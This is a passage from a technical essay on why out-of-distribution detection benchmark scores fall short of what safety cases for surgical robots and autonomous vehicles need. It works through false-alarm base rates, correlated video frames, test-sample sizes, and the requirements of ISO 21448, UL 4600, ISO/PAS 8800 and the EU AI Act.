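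This evidence shows that a detector chosen on ImageNet can't be assumed to suit a surgical camera. It gives some support to detectors that measure distance in several layers of a network, which did best in both PhaKIR and the retinal study. But both studies mostly used images that looked different overall, and neither shows that such a detector would detect an unfamiliar instrument or a misplaced bile duct in an otherwise normal image.

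No result here shows whether a detector's score predicts how much harm it prevents. A useful next experiment would let the detector's alarm stop a robot while it sutures animal tissue, with a surgeon ready to take over. Researchers could drop the needle in some runs, introduce a new instrument under the same camera in others, and leave the rest undisturbed. They could then record missed events, needless handovers and how long after each disturbance the surgeon regains control.

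## What must a safety case show that a benchmark score cannot?

*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. A benchmark score describes how a detector did on one set of images. To rely on that score in a safety case, engineers must also show how often the system will encounter unknown objects and what happens when the detector misses one or raises a false alarm.

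A safety case usually starts with a broad claim, such as that a delivery vehicle is acceptably safe on certain roads. A hazard analysis splits this into narrower claims, for example that the vehicle stops for obstacles its network never learned, and test results support the narrowest ones. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for perception components, the parts that interpret sensor data. In that template, the upper steps follow by deduction, and only the lowest claims rest on generalising from tests. A benchmark result belongs at the lowest level. If a detector flags 94% of the pictures in OpenImage-O, someone still has to argue that this supports a claim about the delivery vehicle.

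### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector matches the best current FPR95 on OpenImage-O, 5.8%. The threshold accepts 95% of the 99,900 normal inputs and rejects the other 4,995. It also rejects about 94 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 1.9% of the 5,089 rejected inputs are OOD.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of normal inputs that it rejects, the share of alarms that are real is

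$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would raise the share of flagged inputs that are OOD to only 2.0%, because the threshold would still flag 5% of in-distribution inputs. A better FPR95 therefore does almost nothing to reduce the proportion of alarms that are false.

Engineers can reduce the false alarms by setting the threshold to accept more normal inputs, but the detector then also accepts more OOD inputs. FPR95 is one point on this trade-off. The table illustrates other points, assuming that the scores of normal and OOD inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that FPR95 is 5.8%.

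| Normal inputs accepted | False alarms | OOD inputs caught, of 100 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,995 | 94 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 999 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 55 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 31 | 75% |

At the setting where most alarms are real, this detector misses more than two-thirds of the unknown objects. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, and the assumption that they do is least reliable in the tails, which the results at 99.9% and above depend on. So an engineer has to measure both error rates at the threshold the system will use.

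The choice of metric can also change which detector looks best. In tests by Mittag and colleagues on agents that learn by trial and error, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, but not for the ninth. They advise developers to decide first whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to disregard alerts. An operator who has seen 50 false alarms for each real one may be slow to react to the next alarm.

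### Consecutive frames

Video frames are not independent, because a strange shadow that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. At the usual threshold, the detector rejects 5% of normal frames. If frames were independent, a camera that records ten frames a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds. If false alarms instead come in runs of 20 frames, the same 5% rate gives the operator one two-second alarm every 40 seconds.

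Correlation between frames also limits the usual remedy of reacting only after several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 14 minutes. When false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, the rule removes none of them, and the system still reacts every 40 seconds.

The same applies to missed objects. If the detector had an independent 94.2% chance of catching an object in each frame, it would miss the object in three successive frames only about once in 5,000 times. But if it misses the object because the object looks like a known class, it will probably miss it in every frame, and the chance of missing all three stays near 5.8%. Engineers can't tell from a benchmark of separate photographs which case is closer to the truth, so they need continuous recordings from the place where the system will work.

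### How often, and how severe

An average miss rate also depends on the mix of objects in the test. Suppose that a vehicle meets 100 unknown objects in a year, of which 90 are pieces of windblown litter and 10 are loads that have fallen from lorries. Detector A misses 2% of the litter and 40% of the loads. Detector B misses 10% of each. On a benchmark with the same mix, A scores better, with a miss rate of 5.8% against B's 10%. But A misses four fallen loads a year and B misses one, so A is four times as dangerous if only the loads can cause a crash.

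A safety case needs the sum over all kinds of object i:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, m_i \, c_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how often the system meets that kind of object, $m_i$ is how often the detector misses it, and $c_i$ is the average harm from a miss. A benchmark can help estimate $m_i$ if it reports results by class. Estimates of the other two have to come from the setting where the system is used.

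Some dangerous inputs are ones the system was designed to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli of the University of York, illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions that the safety case covers. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a European sign because of how its developers set up the training. The safety case has to deal with both kinds of European sign, but a benchmark made of new classes mainly represents inputs like the Chinese sign.

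### Shared failures and safe fallbacks

A monitor adds safety only if it works when the model fails. Suppose a driving network misses 1% of obstacles and its monitor misses 5.8%. If the two fail independently, both miss about one obstacle in 1,700. If the monitor misses every obstacle that the network misses, both miss one in 100, so the monitor adds no safety.

We can expect some overlap between a monitor's errors and the model's, because most benchmarked detectors use the features or logits of the classifier they monitor. For example, when the network in the NINCO tests classified fur seals as sea lions, its detector accepted almost all of them. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are part of the model, from "wrappers", which use a second algorithm. They consider filters efficient but tightly coupled to the model's performance. Wrappers can give independent predictions, although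 developers often build them for a particular model. An engineer can measure the overlap by counting how often the monitor raises an alarm on inputs the model gets wrong.

After an alarm, the system has to do something safe. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, defines the fallback as a response by the driver or the system (ISO, 2022). This response either keeps the vehicle driving or brings it to a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces risk when the vehicle can't complete its trip. At level 3 driving automation, a person has to be ready to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 the system must perform the fallback without one.

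Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind, and a surgical robot that freezes with a needle in tissue leaves the surgeon to free it. Suppose a vehicle makes an emergency stop at each of the 5,089 alarms in the earlier example, and one stop in 1,000 causes a crash. The stops then cause about five crashes, so the monitor prevents more crashes than it causes only if more than about 5% of the unknown objects would otherwise have led to a crash.

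*RESCUE* (2026) calculates break-even points of this kind for a monitor on two robot-control models. The monitor detects a lack of progress in the robot's task rather than OOD inputs, but the calculation is the same. Its threshold was set on validation data to give 5% false alarms, but the rates on new data were 7.25% and 7.04%. Acting on the alarms would have done more good than harm only at false-alarm rates below 1.01% and 0.45%. The usual 5% setting is a convention for comparing detectors, and it was several times too high for the robot.

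### How many test cases a low failure rate requires

Safety targets are often so low that a test set of ordinary size cannot confirm them. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent test case. The chance that it passes n cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, an engineer needs enough cases that a system with that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time:

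$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. The result is known as the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A detector that made no mistakes on the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O would show a miss rate below one in 667. A perfect result on the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O would lower that limit to about one in 5,900. Both limits apply only to objects sampled in the same way as the test images. No current detector comes close to a perfect result.

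Driving targets are much stricter. To show directly that a vehicle crashes less than once in a million hours, a company would need three million hours of driving without a crash. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours. A single crash would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly speaking, the company must also restart the count after any software change that could affect the result.

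Engineers can make the task easier by splitting the target into how often the vehicle meets a dangerous unknown object and how often it then crashes. If it meets one every 1,000 hours, and the target is one crash from this cause per million hours, the monitor and fallback together can fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. Showing that takes 3,000 staged encounters without a failure, which is expensive but possible. If every miss led to a crash, a monitor that missed 5.8% of these objects would cause 58 times as many crashes as the target allows.

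The split works only if the assumed encounter rate is right, and that rate has to come from operational data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) observes that existing arguments for numerical safety targets rely mainly on statistical tests. It proposes an argument structure that adds evidence from operation and uses a mathematical model to justify how the two kinds of evidence are combined.

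The encounters also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of one ladder on one road count as something close to a single case.

### What the standards and laws require

The main standards and laws for these systems mostly require developers to choose and justify their own targets. None appears to name an OOD benchmark or set a detection score that every system must reach.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example because its software can't interpret the surroundings. It applies to driving automation from level 1 to level 5, including functions that use machine learning. A separate clause on unknown scenarios requires developers to evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous situations they haven't identified and to document the results.

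Developers set an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as one accident per X kilometres. They then choose a validation target to show they have met it, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. ISO leaves X and Y to the developer. The contents of a draft from ISO (2021) list a worked example on the acceptable rate of false activations in automatic emergency braking, so the draft considers false alarms as well as missed hazards. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, according to its catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

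UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. UL, its publisher, says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Assessors instead check whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. The standard itself, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient".

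ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most specific guidance on AI in vehicles. It sets out principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The guidance covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function, so a learned OOD detector would need its own safety requirements.

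ISO's August 2024 draft of the same document includes a section on OOD data and its mitigation in an informative annex, which offers advice and adds no requirement. Typical performance metrics for machine learning also appear in an informative annex.

The EU's AI Act has more legal force but is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no minimum. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this.

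These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The later date applies to surgical robots. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

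Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle-approval law. The amendment also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

The EU does not yet require a score, but that may change. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that technical standards are still to come and that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them. A provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards could name a test, although ISO's experience with vehicles suggests that a single threshold for all uses is unlikely.

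In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled software in medical devices. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use, and planning how to monitor performance after the device goes on sale.

### What a benchmark can contribute

Benchmarks are a cheap way to screen out weak detectors before expensive tests. A detector that accepts most unknown objects in clear photographs as familiar is unlikely to protect a vehicle, provided the photographs resemble the scenes the vehicle will encounter. But a team that needed a detector for surgical images could have discarded the best ones by screening on ImageNet.

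Benchmarks can also reveal failures that an average score hides. NINCO's results by class show which lookalikes a detector accepts as known classes, and its synthetic images show whether the detector would miss a covered or broken camera. According to UL, the UL 4600 standard requires a hazard log. Engineers could record each of these failures there and analyse how it would affect the system.

The third use is regression testing, repeating the same test after every change to the software. At a miss rate of 5.8%, a detector misses about 1,020 of the images in OpenImage-O. If an update raised the rate by one percentage point, the detector would miss about 176 more, an increase far larger than the sampling error of roughly a third of a point. The test can therefore show that an update made the detector worse, even if the score is a poor measure of risk on the road.

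Developers who use a benchmark repeatedly may gradually fit their detectors to its public images. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this risk for its own published anomalies and recommends testing on types of anomaly that developers haven't seen.

Assurance researchers who favour OOD detection use it for more than a final score. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify the detector's performance numerically at the start, for example as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no measurable target. Engineers can then use OOD methods to find gaps in the training data and include detection results among the criteria for release. Once the system is in operation, they can log the detector's alarms and revise the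 safety argument in response.

They also criticise a tendency to treat metrics "as a guarantee of safety" and point out that a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, since a system may handle it well. Hodge and colleagues found only limited work on verifying OOD detectors for safety-critical uses, and most of the research they reviewed examined how OOD data affects the machine-learning component but not how it affects the whole system.
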